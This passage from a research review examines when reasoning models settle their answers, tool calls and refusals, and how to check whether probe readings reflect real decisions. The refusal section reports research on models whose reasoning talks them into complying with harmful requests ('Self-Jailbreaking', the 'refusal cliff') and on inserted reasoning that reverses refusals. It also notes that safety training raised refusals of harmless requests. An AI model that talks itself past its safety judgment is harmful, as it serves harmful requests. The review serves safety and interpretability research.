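| Boppana: DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 33% | Kept 101% |
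| Boppana: GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 61% | Kept 95% |
| Boppana: GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 26% | Kept 98% |
| Datta: Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 42% | Lost 2 points |
| Datta: Qwen3-4B, numeric answers | 25% | Lost 1 point |
| Datta: Qwen3-4B, numeric answers | 52% | Lost 19 points |
| Scalena: GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics | 26% | Kept 98% |
| Scalena: GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics | 39% | Kept 89% |

The rows for Boppana and colleagues use Goodfire's figures for stopping once the probe is 95% confident. The paper's headline figures are savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond. It also reports that stopping at 80% confidence saves 50% on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 97% of the accuracy. These differences come largely from where the researchers set the threshold, so a saving is hard to interpret without the corresponding accuracy.

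Datta and colleagues' results show that the loss can rise quickly as the probe saves more tokens. They report a loss of roughly 4% in the text when the probe saves 1,000 tokens on numeric questions, but their detailed results show a loss of 19 points at 1,048 tokens. Random stopping saved 952 tokens with a loss of 22 points, so the probe had little advantage at that level. It was much better than random stopping at smaller savings.

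Accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, because new errors can cancel out corrections. Boppana and colleagues also took the probe's prediction as the answer instead of asking the model for one. Their savings therefore show that the hidden states contain enough information to answer the question. They don't show that the model had stopped deliberating, or that the probe reads a decision.

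Reasoning on logic puzzles was harder to cut short. On ZebraLogic, whose puzzles require a long series of deductions, the probe that Scalena and colleagues had trained on mathematics shortened GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning by only 6%, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

### How far difficulty explains the results

Much of the disagreement over whether models decide early comes from the choice of questions. When a model can recall a fact or match a request to an obvious tool, the answer is often readable before the reasoning starts. When the answer depends on intermediate results, as in arithmetic or deduction, it usually appears later. The studies by Boppana, Datta and Cox all show this pattern, despite using different methods and models.

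Scalena and colleagues argue that model family matters more than question difficulty. On the same four benchmarks, Gemma 4 usually reached its boundary after 13% to 23% of the reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. But the researchers had removed every chain where the model could answer correctly without reasoning or where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This excluded the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the earliest answers, which made the effect of difficulty look smaller.

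The percentages also depend on how much a model writes after it settles on an answer. If two models need 300 tokens to find an answer, and one stops at 600 while the other keeps checking until 1,500, their boundaries fall at 50% and 20%. Part of the gap between families could therefore come from how much they recheck rather than how soon they decide.

Even so, the models differed on hard questions, where GPT-OSS-120B's text still lagged behind its hidden states. On GPQA-Diamond, the gap between how fast the probe and the monitor improved was 0.227 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.012 for DeepSeek-R1.

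Models do not always settle their answers latest on the hardest questions. Datta and colleagues report 5.2% accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and 72.7% on AIME 2026. Yet the smoothed answer never changed on 49% of the exam questions, compared with 27% of the AIME problems. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question may settle on a guess and keep it because its reasoning produces no grounds for changing it.

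Forecasting is another hard task where models often settle on an answer early. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model had to answer immediately, without reasoning. On 67% of questions, that answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning. Reasoning mostly made the model more confident in the leading answer and raised accuracy by only 1.9 points.

Whether reasoning helps may therefore predict when a model settles its answer better than difficulty does, but this pattern also has exceptions. In the tests by Cox and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning on logical deduction, more than any other model, yet its answers could also be read most accurately before the reasoning began, with an AUROC of 0.878. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest AUROC, 0.688. A capable model may work out part of a problem before it starts writing and still need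 to write out its reasoning to finish.

Models can also settle early on a wrong answer to an easy question. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Reasoning barely helped, although 9 of the 10 correct answers came from runs that used it. An earlier version seemed to show a larger benefit because a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off many chains before they reached an answer. The experiment used a single question, chosen because it misleads models, but it shows that an early answer can come from a misleading association as well as from knowledge.

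*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that answer questions about pictures. Among questions the models got wrong, the correct option was slightly ahead on average before the reasoning began, but the wrong option overtook it by the end of the first quarter of the reasoning and stayed ahead. Selecting questions the models got wrong guarantees that the wrong option wins eventually, but not that it takes the lead so early.

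## Finding when a reasoning model decides to refuse

A reasoning model could use its chain of thought to weigh whether a request is safe. Three studies of open-weight models seem to disagree about whether this happens. Ri and colleagues conclude that whether a model will refuse is usually settled before it writes any reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the same request can lead to a refusal or an answer, depending on which chain of thought the model happens to write. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, argue that some models lean toward refusing through nearly all of their reasoning and lose that tendency in the last few tokens.

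### How often the reasoning changes the verdict

Ri and colleagues report that a probe can predict refusal at the first token of the reasoning with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. They seem to have scored the 2,500 harmful prompts and 6,750 harmless ones separately, since the AUROC for all of them together was higher, at 0.90 to 0.97. The separate scores are more informative, because a probe can't do well on harmful prompts alone just by recognising harm. It could still do fairly well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, answered 23% of the prompts in one harmful collection and 45% in the other. The text-only control used just the first token of the reasoning, so it doesn't rule this out.

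To see what the rest of the reasoning adds, Ri and colleagues generated eight chains for each prompt and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They sampled eight final replies from each cut and calculated how much the verdicts varied:

continuation variance = average of 4q(1 − q)

Here q is the share of refusals among the eight replies from one cut. The value is 1 if four of the eight are refusals, 0.44 if seven are, and 0 if all eight are. If a coin toss decided each reply, the value would average 0.875. In all four models, the average was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut and fell further at later cuts.

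Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first 20% of the reasoning. But the formula measures variance only among replies from the same cut. The model appears to have answered at each cut without resuming its reasoning. If so, a chain could produce eight refusals at the 20% cut and eight answers at the end, and both variances would be 0 even though the verdict had reversed.

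Turning the reasoning off tests its influence more directly. With 32 replies per prompt with reasoning and 32 without, the majority verdict stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. Reasoning made no model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three of the four models tended to answer more requests of both kinds, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both.

The text can also look more deliberative than it is. Ri and colleagues had three other language models label each sentence in a sample of chains as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards answering, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the chains swung between refusal and answering at least once. For each swing, the researchers sampled 100 replies from the text before it and 100 from the text after. About 74% of the swings came when the outcome was already locked, meaning at least 95% of the replies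 sampled before the swing gave the same verdict.

Between 71% and 92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect on the verdict. The rest nearly always moved the verdict in the direction the text suggested. Written deliberation can therefore affect refusal, though it rarely did in these models.

### Holding the chain of thought fixed

If the chain of thought had no influence on refusal, replies that follow the same chain would vary as much as replies that follow different ones. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this on their 1,946 prompts and 500 extra borderline ones, with five chains per prompt and five replies per chain. Another model scored each reply from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a specific and convincing answer).

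The researchers then compared the standard deviation of all the replies to a prompt with that of the replies that follow a single chain. Suppose a prompt has two chains with five replies each, and every reply scores 0 after the first chain and 1 after the second. The standard deviation is 0 within each chain and 0.5 across all ten replies, so the choice of chain accounts for all the variation. If each chain instead led to a similar mix of refusals and answers, the two standard deviations would be close together.

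| Model | All replies to a prompt | Replies to one chain | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Some of this reduction comes from the size of the groups. Suppose a model answers a certain request 10% of the time, whichever chain it writes. About 59% of groups of five replies would then contain no answers and have a standard deviation of 0. The expected average standard deviation would be about 0.17 within chains and 0.28 across all 25 replies, a reduction of 38% even though the chain has no influence. When every reply scores 0 or 1, this effect can produce a reduction of at most about 59%, so it doesn't explain the result for GPT-OSS-20B, but it could explain much of the result for Qwen3-8B.

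Individual prompts give clearer evidence. In one, the user asked GPT-OSS-20B for a social media post arguing for a ban on surrogacy. Two of the model's five reasoning chains led to answers, with average scores of 1.00 and 0.95 over ten replies each. The other three led to a refusal every time. For this request, the verdict depended on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

### Where borderline requests are settled

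Yamaguchi and colleagues next looked for the point in the chain where such verdicts form. For each of two models, they took 32 prompts on which the verdict varied greatly between chains but hardly at all within them. After each sentence of a chain, they regenerated the rest of the reasoning and the reply ten times.

The verdicts of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B usually stopped varying within the first few sentences of reasoning, and often after the first. In GPT-OSS-20B, the variation declined gradually over the course of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a *distilled* model, meaning it learned from text written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

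In the distilled Llama, small differences in the wording of the first sentence could reverse the verdict. For one harmful request, five openings with similar meanings produced average scores from 0.00 to 0.98. The same openings had broadly similar effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the same teacher. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models picked up the association between opening wording and verdict from DeepSeek-R1. They didn't try the openings on a model with a different teacher, so the effect may be more general.

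The contrast between the distilled Llama and GPT-OSS-20B has several possible explanations. The two models differ in size as well as training, and the researchers chose a separate set of prompts for each. They also measured position as a share of the chain, so the first sentence takes up a fifth of the scale in a chain of five sentences but only a fiftieth in a chain of fifty. If GPT-OSS-20B wrote shorter chains, its verdicts would seem to settle more gradually.

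### A refusal score that drops at the end

Yin and colleagues tracked refusal through the reasoning with a probe instead of resampling. They trained the probe on last-layer hidden states at the final token before the reply, then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt. They call the probability the probe gives the *refusal score*.

In several models that often answer harmful requests, including the distilled Llama and Qwen models, the score rose and stayed high for most of the reasoning. It then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens, the fixed markers that close the reasoning. Yin and colleagues call this drop the *refusal cliff*. Models that refused harmful requests more reliably, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, showed little or no drop.

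Since the closing markers are the same in every chain, the researchers looked for the attention heads responsible for the drop. They ran each head's output at that point through the probe on its own:

head's contribution = w · o + b

Here o is what the head adds to the residual stream, and w and b are the probe's weights and constant. Most heads had little effect on the score, but a small group lowered it sharply. Silencing the 3% of heads that lowered it most cut the rate of harmful replies to below 10%. The paper describes no comparison with silencing the same number of other heads, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on silencing these heads in particular.

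Yin and colleagues also used the drop to choose training data, a method they call *Cliff-as-a-Judge*. For each harmful prompt, they calculated a misalignment score:

misalignment score = refusal score on the plateau − refusal score at the end

A prompt with a plateau of 0.9 and a final score of 0.2 gets 0.7. The researchers picked the 700 examples with the highest scores from a safety dataset of about 40,000 and trained the two distilled models on them. The table shows how often each model then gave a harmful reply, on direct harmful requests from JailbreakBench and on jailbreaks from WildJailbreak:

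| Training examples | Llama, direct | Qwen, direct | Llama, jailbreaks | Qwen, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5,616 chosen by a language model | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 700 chosen by the drop | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The 700 examples gave most of the benefit of the full dataset, and the models kept slightly more of their general ability. But the listed comparisons don't include 700 examples picked at random, which might have worked nearly as well. The results also don't show how often the trained models refused harmless requests, which safety training can make much more common. When Ri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 safety examples from another method, the share of harmful prompts it answered fell from 86.9% to 41.0%, but the share of harmless prompts it refused rose from 6.0% to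 45.5%.

### Recognised harm or an intention to refuse

The refusal score may not measure an intention to refuse. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered, so the probe could have reached its accuracy of more than 95% on new examples of the same kind by detecting whether the prompt was harmful.

The researchers also trained the probe only at the closing token and then applied it to the earlier reasoning. A passage about stealing credit card numbers could get a high score because of its topic, whatever the model did next.

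This changes the meaning of the plateau. Yin and colleagues take it as evidence that the model intends to refuse until the closing markers, where certain heads suppress that intention. A model could instead recognise the harm throughout its reasoning but be on course to answer from early on. The score would then drop at the closing markers because the hidden state there reflects the upcoming reply more than the topic of the request. Similarly, in Hauke and colleagues' medical test, concern about safety appeared while the model read requests that it went on to answer.

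Training a probe on harmful prompts alone, some refused and some answered, can separate these readings. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) did this with the same two distilled models in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* They measured accuracy with F1, which penalises both missed refusals and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect probe. Their probes scored 56 for the distilled Qwen and 58 for the distilled Llama, compared with 23 and 26 for guessing. On a second measure, a classifier that read only the reasoning text did as well as the probes or better.

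Predicting refusal was much harder when a prompt's harmfulness no longer indicated whether the model would refuse. Much of the earlier probe's accuracy therefore probably came from telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The comparison is inexact, because F1 and accuracy are different measures and Chan and colleagues took their hidden states from the ends of sentences rather than from the closing marker.

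Ri and colleagues' measurements also suggest caution about the plateau. At each point in the reasoning, they compared the hidden states of chains that ended in refusal with those of chains that ended in an answer:

separation = (distance between the group averages)² / variation within the groups

The separation was high at the first token, low through the middle and high again at the end, including in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The dip can occur without the models becoming undecided, because the separation also falls when the chains discuss different things and the variation within the groups rises. For example, if the averages stay 4 apart, raising that variation from 8 to 64 lowers the separation from 2 to 0.25. Still, the dip makes it hard to read a verdict from a single hidden state in the middle of the reasoning, where the refusal score plateaus.

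In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) took refusal directions from ordinary chat models and applied them to distilled models from the same families, including the two that Yin and colleagues tested. On harmful prompts, the refusal signal fell sharply at the first token the model generated, whereas Yin and colleagues' measure lasted until the end of the reasoning. A single intention to refuse can't do both, so the two measures must track different things.

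The drop at the first token may reflect the model's next word more than its decision about whether to refuse. The distilled models nearly always began their reasoning with a word such as "Okay", even when they later refused. A chat model about to refuse would start its apology at that point, so directions taken from chat models could register "Okay" as a drop in refusal.

The first word of the reasoning still affected the reply. When Yang and colleagues made it a safety-related word, harmful replies fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the distilled Llama and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the distilled Qwen.

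The refusal cliff is still informative even if the plateau reflects recognised harm. Silencing the heads behind the drop changed the models' replies, so those heads seem to influence the verdict. Yin and colleagues also found that ending the reasoning early made the drop smaller and refusals more common, which suggests that the reasoning text moved these models towards answering. Neither result shows that the verdict changes at the closing markers. The success of Cliff-as-a-Judge doesn't show this either, because a request that a model recognises as harmful but still answers is a useful training example whether or not the model ever intended to refuse it.

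### How the findings fit together

A first-token probe can have a high average AUROC even when the reasoning decides many of the verdicts. Suppose a model always refuses 300 of 1,000 prompts and always answers another 300. On the remaining 400, the verdict depends on its reasoning, and half end in refusal. A probe at the first token ranks the certain refusals highest and the certain answers lowest, but can't separate the 400 in between. Its AUROC is 0.92, and it classifies 80% of the prompts correctly if it guesses on the uncertain ones. Both figures are within the ranges that Ri and colleagues report.

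The true share is probably smaller in some models. A prompt that a model refuses half the time has a standard deviation of about 0.5 in Yamaguchi and colleagues' test. GPT-OSS-20B's average of 0.045 would result if about 9% of prompts were evenly split and the rest always got the same verdict. For the distilled Llama, the figure is 42%. These are rough estimates, since real prompts can be unevenly split and replies can be partial answers, but they show how both studies can be right about GPT-OSS-20B. Its verdict is predictable on most prompts and forms gradually on a small number of borderline ones. Predictable verdicts can sometimes be changed, since Reblitz-Richardson reversed several of this model's refusals by inserting reasoning for the opposite verdict.

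Training may explain some of the remaining differences. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about safety rules in its chain of thought, while DeepSeek documents no safety-specific training for its distilled models. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a distilled model may learn to write text that looks like deliberation without learning to use it. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies how models decide whether to join a conversation, also suggests that training matters. A model that had learned to reason about this decision formed it mostly near the end of its reasoning, while a model trained to classify directly had decided before it began.

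Training can also make reasoning work against safety. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that models trained to reason about maths or code sometimes justified complying with harmful requests, for instance by assuming that the user had an innocent purpose. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2026) describes models that recognise a request as harmful and then override that judgment in later steps. Both findings are consistent with a verdict that shifts during the reasoning rather than reversing suddenly at the end. This may not be common in other models, since *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that current reasoning models rarely explore unsafe lines of thought. When they do, the final answer tends to become more harmful.

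Text that changes a model's verdict doesn't necessarily help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. When Ri and colleagues started Olmo-3-7B-Think's reasoning with a five-word reminder to think about safety, the model answered 30.7% of harmful prompts instead of 70.6%, but it also refused 49.1% of harmless ones, up from 21.2%. Much of the improvement on harmful prompts came from a greater tendency to refuse in general.

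## Checking that a readable answer is a decision

A probe can predict a model's answer in advance even if the model hasn't yet decided. The probe may detect a feature of the prompt that predicts the outcome, such as the absence of any suitable tool. It may detect the word the model is about to write, which needn't be its final answer. A probe with enough adjustable weights may also memorize its labels, whatever the hidden states contain.

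### The next mention and the final answer

A model's reasoning text often names several candidate answers before the model settles on one. Just before each name, the hidden state must contain the information the model needs to write it. If that name is also the final answer, a probe for the final answer can score well at that point by detecting only the next word.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated these signals by training two probes at the same position, one for the next candidate the model mentions and one for its final answer. They used DecisionDepth, a set of artificial puzzles in which every candidate plays the same role and appears at a random place, so surface features don't reveal the answer. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of 1,040 puzzles by writing out its reasoning. In 353 of these solutions, the model named a wrong candidate before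 the right one. The researchers took the last layer's hidden state just before that first wrong name.

| Target of the probe | Accuracy | Baseline | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next candidate mentioned | 0.966 | 0.234 | 0.732 |
| Final answer | 0.221 | 0.186 | 0.035 |

The baselines differ because the next candidate at these positions is always a wrong one. In a puzzle with five candidates, guessing finds the final answer one time in five, but a probe that had learned only to avoid the right answer would find the next mention one time in four. The *emission gap* is the difference between the two margins:

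emission gap = (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70

The 95% interval runs from 0.648 to 0.744. The final answer's margin was too small to count as a detection under a rule the researchers had fixed beforehand. Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 0.575 on the same task. Qwen3.5-4B had a gap of 0.511 on a public set of logic puzzles, though some of those positions came after the model had named the answer.

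The gap appeared at layer 20 of 32 as well as at the last layer, where a large gap might be unsurprising because that layer has to prepare the next token. At layer 20, the probes scored 0.906 for the next mention and 0.212 for the final answer. At layer 16, neither was readable.

The researchers also followed the final answer's readability up to the point where the model first named it in its conclusion:

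| Position | Accuracy for the final answer |
|---|---|
| 16 tokens before the mention | 0.182 |
| 4 tokens before | 0.393 |
| 1 token before | 0.857 |
| 2 tokens after | 0.389 |

The first figure is no better than chance. The fall after the mention also suggests that the probe isn't reading a decision, because a settled decision shouldn't fade as soon as the model has written it down. The peak therefore probably reflects the word the model is about to write. A decision could still exist in a form that this small probe can't detect, or at earlier tokens that attention heads can read from.

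### A case where the final answer dominates

Han and colleagues found the opposite order in Qwen3-8B when they let it reason at length about MMLU questions. This time, like Boppana and colleagues before them, they used an attention probe over all the reasoning so far. They tested the probe wherever the next option letter in the text differed from the model's final answer.

Over 467 questions, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 0.628 at layer 22, while the probe for the next mention beat its own by 0.230, so the emission gap was about −0.40. The next mention is harder to predict because it keeps changing during a question while the final answer stays the same, so these margins don't measure how much information the model holds about each target.

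The final-answer probe seems to follow the model's own answer. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe's prediction matched the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. The probe also beat its baseline by 0.402 before the reasoning had referred to any option letter, so it can't have just copied a letter from the text. But it may have detected a leading option that the model could still abandon.

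Neither result can be generalised yet, because the two experiments differ in model, task, token positions, probe type and whether the model used its reasoning mode. Han and colleagues tried to separate some of these factors by testing Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B on both tasks with the attention probe. On DecisionDepth, the probe for the next mention failed to train reliably in either model, which left no usable comparison. This failure is little evidence about the hidden states, since the smaller probe had decoded the next mention almost perfectly in Qwen3.5-4B.

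On MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer, by 0.356 at layer 19. The researchers call this result exploratory because they changed their rules after a training check failed. If it holds, the choice of model can't be the whole explanation, since the same model shows both orders. The task may matter more, because DecisionDepth answers require several steps, whereas many MMLU answers require only recall. The early-decision studies found that models tend to settle on recalled answers sooner. But the probe and the positions changed along with the task, so this explanation remains untested.

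### The causal tests

Han and colleagues also tried to find out whether the signals affect what the model does. They steered Qwen3.5-4B's hidden states at layer 20 in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for a different candidate. To check the method, they first steered at the point where the model writes its answer, which should have changed the answer, but none of the 400 answers changed. The researchers draw no causal conclusion, because the method failed where it was most likely to work and a lack of effect elsewhere would therefore be uninformative.

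They then tried activation patching. At a position just before the model named one candidate, they replaced the whole layer-20 hidden state with one from elsewhere in the same text:

| Source of the copied state | Model names the other candidate | Model still names the original |
|---|---|---|
| Just before a mention of the other candidate | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| A random position | 8.6% | 52.4% |
| Another mention of the original candidate | 0.6% | 98.2% |
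| Random noise of equal size | 0.3% | 99.0% |

The controls show that the effect depends on which candidate the copied state was about to name. A state from a random position stopped the model from naming the original candidate nearly half the time, but seldom made it name the other one. If the researchers had counted only whether the mention changed, and compared that with noise, much of the apparent effect would have come from inserting a state that did not fit the text.

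Han and colleagues acknowledge that the swap was almost certain to succeed, because the state before a word must contain the information the later layers need to write it. The more interesting result is that the final answer changed in only 0.5% of the swapped runs, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The model might have answered without using the false mention or corrected it in later text. The researchers had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as none, so they don't conclude that the final answer is independent of the swapped state.

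### A checklist for probes and interventions

| Check | What researchers do | Fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Next-mention probe | Predict the next candidate at the same position | The probe reads the word about to be written |
| Prompt-text baseline | Train a classifier on the prompt's text alone | The probe reads a feature of the prompt |
| Shuffled labels | Train the same probe on scrambled labels | The assumed chance level is too low, or test data leak into training |
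| Control task | Train the probe on arbitrary labels that it could memorise | The probe learns the labels itself |
| Planted signal | Add a known answer signal to the hidden states | The probe is too weak to find an answer that is there |
| Held-out prompt types | Test on a kind of prompt absent from training | The probe relies on quirks of one dataset |
| Random directions | Steer along other directions by an equal amount | Any disturbance of that size would change the behaviour |
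| Patching controls | Copy states that lack the information under test | The effect comes from the act of copying |

Training a probe on shuffled labels can show that the true chance level is higher than it seems. When Han and colleagues tested a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model on multiple-choice questions, the probe for the next option scored 0.794 and the probe for the final answer scored 0.303. A probe trained on shuffled next-option labels scored 0.426, above the 0.333 expected from guessing among three options. The model tended to discuss the options in order, which made some letters more likely than others to come next. The researchers therefore don't count this test as support for their main result.

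A similar problem arises in *Why2Speak*, which uses a probe to predict which of five kinds of contribution a conversation needs. The probe scored 0.506 before the reasoning began. With shuffled labels it scored about 0.29, so comparing the result with the usual chance level of 0.20 would exaggerate the probe's success.

Control tasks, which Han and colleagues credit to a 2019 paper by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, test whether a probe's high score reflects the hidden states or the probe's capacity. Suppose the same 50 tools appear in the training and test prompts. A researcher could toss a coin for each tool and train a probe to predict the result from the hidden state. If this probe scored 0.90 and a probe for real tool calls scored 0.92, memorising which label goes with each tool could explain nearly all of the second score.

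Memorisation is easier to spot when the test examples share nothing with the training examples that a probe could memorise. Han and colleagues trained four probes of increasing size to read a model's final answer before the model did any reasoning. Accuracy on the training examples rose from 0.300 with the simplest probe to 0.959 with one that had 6.3 million weights. On new examples, no probe scored above 0.193, against a baseline of 0.176.

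Planted signals guard against the opposite error, in which an answer seems absent because the probe is too weak to find it. Han and colleagues added a representation of the correct candidate to Qwen3.5-4B's hidden states on DecisionDepth and retrained the probe for the final answer. The probe scored 0.975 with the signal at full strength, 0.317 at a tenth and 0.249 at a thirtieth, compared with 0.221 without planting. It could therefore have found a fairly faint signal of this kind, but the model may represent its own answer along a different direction.

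In an MMLU test of the hidden state at the end of the prompt, the probe at first failed to find even a planted answer, so the researchers treated the result as uninformative. After they changed how they represented the options, the probe found the planted signal 88.2% of the time at a tenth of full strength, but it scored only 0.266 on the natural hidden states, where chance is 0.25.

Probes can also fail when the prompts change. In *Why2Speak*, a probe trained on short, reconstructed conversations performed near chance on full ones. The probe may have learned a quirk of the short conversations, or the model may represent the same choice differently in longer prompts. Either way, a probe's score on one kind of prompt is weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

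Random directions used as controls for steering should be the same size as the direction being tested. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Qwen3-8B that controls whether its reply begins with a tool call. Subtracting this direction at 1.5 times its normal strength stopped all the tool calls in a test set. A random direction of the same size stopped 16.2% of them, so disturbance alone can cause part of such an effect. Hidden states vary in few ways at the marker just before a reply, so random directions used there should also match that variation, as in Reblitz-Richardson's tests.

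Steering may work merely by raising the score of an output word, and a comparison with random directions can't rule this out. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, steered models from one tool to another and compared their direction with one built from the output weights of the tools' names. Random directions switched at most 3 of 210 tool pairs. At the last layer, the name-based direction worked at least as well as theirs, so success there could come from promoting a word. At middle layers, their direction switched more calls than the name-based one in all three models they examined closely, which suggests that it carries part of the choice itself.

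### Would the prompt alone predict a tool call?

Esakkiraja and colleagues predicted tool calls before the model had written any reasoning, but they don't report a classifier that used only the prompt. The hidden state at that point depends entirely on the prompt, so whatever the probe reads is determined by the prompt too. It could be the model's choice or something simpler that predicts the choice.

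*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) accepts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both guessing the most common label and a classifier trained on the prompt's text. The text classifier should be strong. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses four baselines: short sequences of characters, words and word pairs, surface statistics such as sentence length, and the model's input embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a baseline that combined seven text features with the model's observed choice scored 0.195, while the probe scored 0.020, even though the researchers had chosen a target meant to resist simple shortcuts.

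For one of the two benchmarks in the tool-call study, the tool list alone would probably predict little. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) built *When2Call* from existing questions that a tool could answer. They kept each question as a case for calling the tool, then had a language model write up to two variants, one that the tool couldn't answer and one missing a required detail. The same tools therefore usually appear with both outcomes.

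The main exception is a group of 258 questions with no tools at all, among 2,357 questions that shouldn't lead to a call. If a model behaved as the benchmark intends and an empty list were the only clue, the AUROC would be:

(258 / 2,357) × 1 + (2,099 / 2,357) × 0.5 ≈ 0.55

The list contains another small clue about whether the model should call a tool. Ross and colleagues wrote the variant with a missing detail only for tools that require at least two details, so those tools appear more often in cases where the model shouldn't call.

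The wording of the request could reveal much more. People wrote the questions that call for a tool, while a language model wrote the others, so a classifier might succeed by detecting who wrote the request. Requests with a missing detail may also contain fewer names and numbers. A text baseline should therefore include the request as well as the tools, and all versions of a question should be kept together in either the training data or the test data.

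The published counts differ, so they don't show how well such a baseline would do. Esakkiraja and colleagues describe about 57% of the test questions as calling for a tool and 12% as calling for a direct answer, while Ross and colleagues report 35% and 0%. The higher figures might describe what the models did, which the probe had to predict, but Esakkiraja and colleagues present these figures as the benchmark's correct labels.

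In the other benchmark, according to Ross and colleagues, the tools in the no-call cases often have little to do with the request. The tool list alone wouldn't reveal a mismatch, but a program that counted the words shared by the request and the tool descriptions might detect many mismatches, and so predict the model's choice without access to the model.

Other work on tools suggests that this concern is realistic. Wu and colleagues compared their readings of hidden states with a sentence encoder, a separate model that turns text into numbers. The encoder saw only the user's request, yet it identified the right tool about as well as the readings did. The test concerns which tool a request needs, not whether to call one, but it shows how much can be predicted from the request alone.

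In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the model's hidden state before it replied to predict whether a task needed a tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. Their easy tasks include 20 + 20 and their hard ones include arithmetic with trillions, so the length of the numbers could partly predict the label. But the AUROC was still 0.88 to 0.96 among hard tasks alone, so difficulty doesn't fully explain the result. The label records whether the model fails without a tool, which is a reason to call one but doesn't show that the model decided to, and the models often called tools they didn't need.

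Gong and colleagues measured directly how parts of the prompt affect the choice, with Qwen3-8B replying at once instead of reasoning first. They removed either the tool descriptions or the template that shows how to format a call. The table gives the average probability that the reply began with a call:

| Parts included | Neutral request | Request to analyse or discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 85% | 0.4% |
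| No format template | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| No tool descriptions | 95% | 41% |
| Format template alone | 100% | 99.5% |

The format template made the model tend to call tools, and the tool descriptions made that tendency depend more on the request. A probe trained on prompts with and without the template could predict calls well by detecting the template.

In their main experiment, Gong and colleagues changed only one verb in each pair of prompts, such as "write" or "discuss". The tool list therefore can't predict the choice within a pair, but the verb predicts it perfectly, so a successful probe wouldn't be evidence of a decision. They relied on patching instead. Copying the hidden state at the last prompt token after layer 24 restored the tool call in every test pair, which shows that this state can determine the choice. Because the model didn't reason first, the result doesn't show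 whether a reasoning model chooses before it starts to write.

*Why2Speak* compares a probe with a text baseline on a reasoning model that chooses whether to join a conversation or stay silent. Before the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.664 and the text baseline's was 0.631. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976. In a version of the model trained to decide without reasoning, the probe scored 0.997 before the reply, and the text baseline scored 0.621. A probe can therefore easily beat the text baseline when the model has really decided early. The low score before reasoning came from short conversations of a single kind. In full conversations, the probe had a modest advantage over the text baseline.

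Even within tool use, some choices seem to form later than others. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) reports this for Qwen3-4B, one of the models Esakkiraja and colleagues tested. The paper uses average precision, which is high when most of the cases a detector scores highest are real. For unnecessary tool calls, average precision rose from 0.083 at the end of the prompt to 0.676 at the end of the reasoning. Failures to make a needed call were already readable at the end of the prompt, with average precision between 0.81 and 0.93 across the Qwen3 models tested. A single AUROC for all tool choices can hide this difference.

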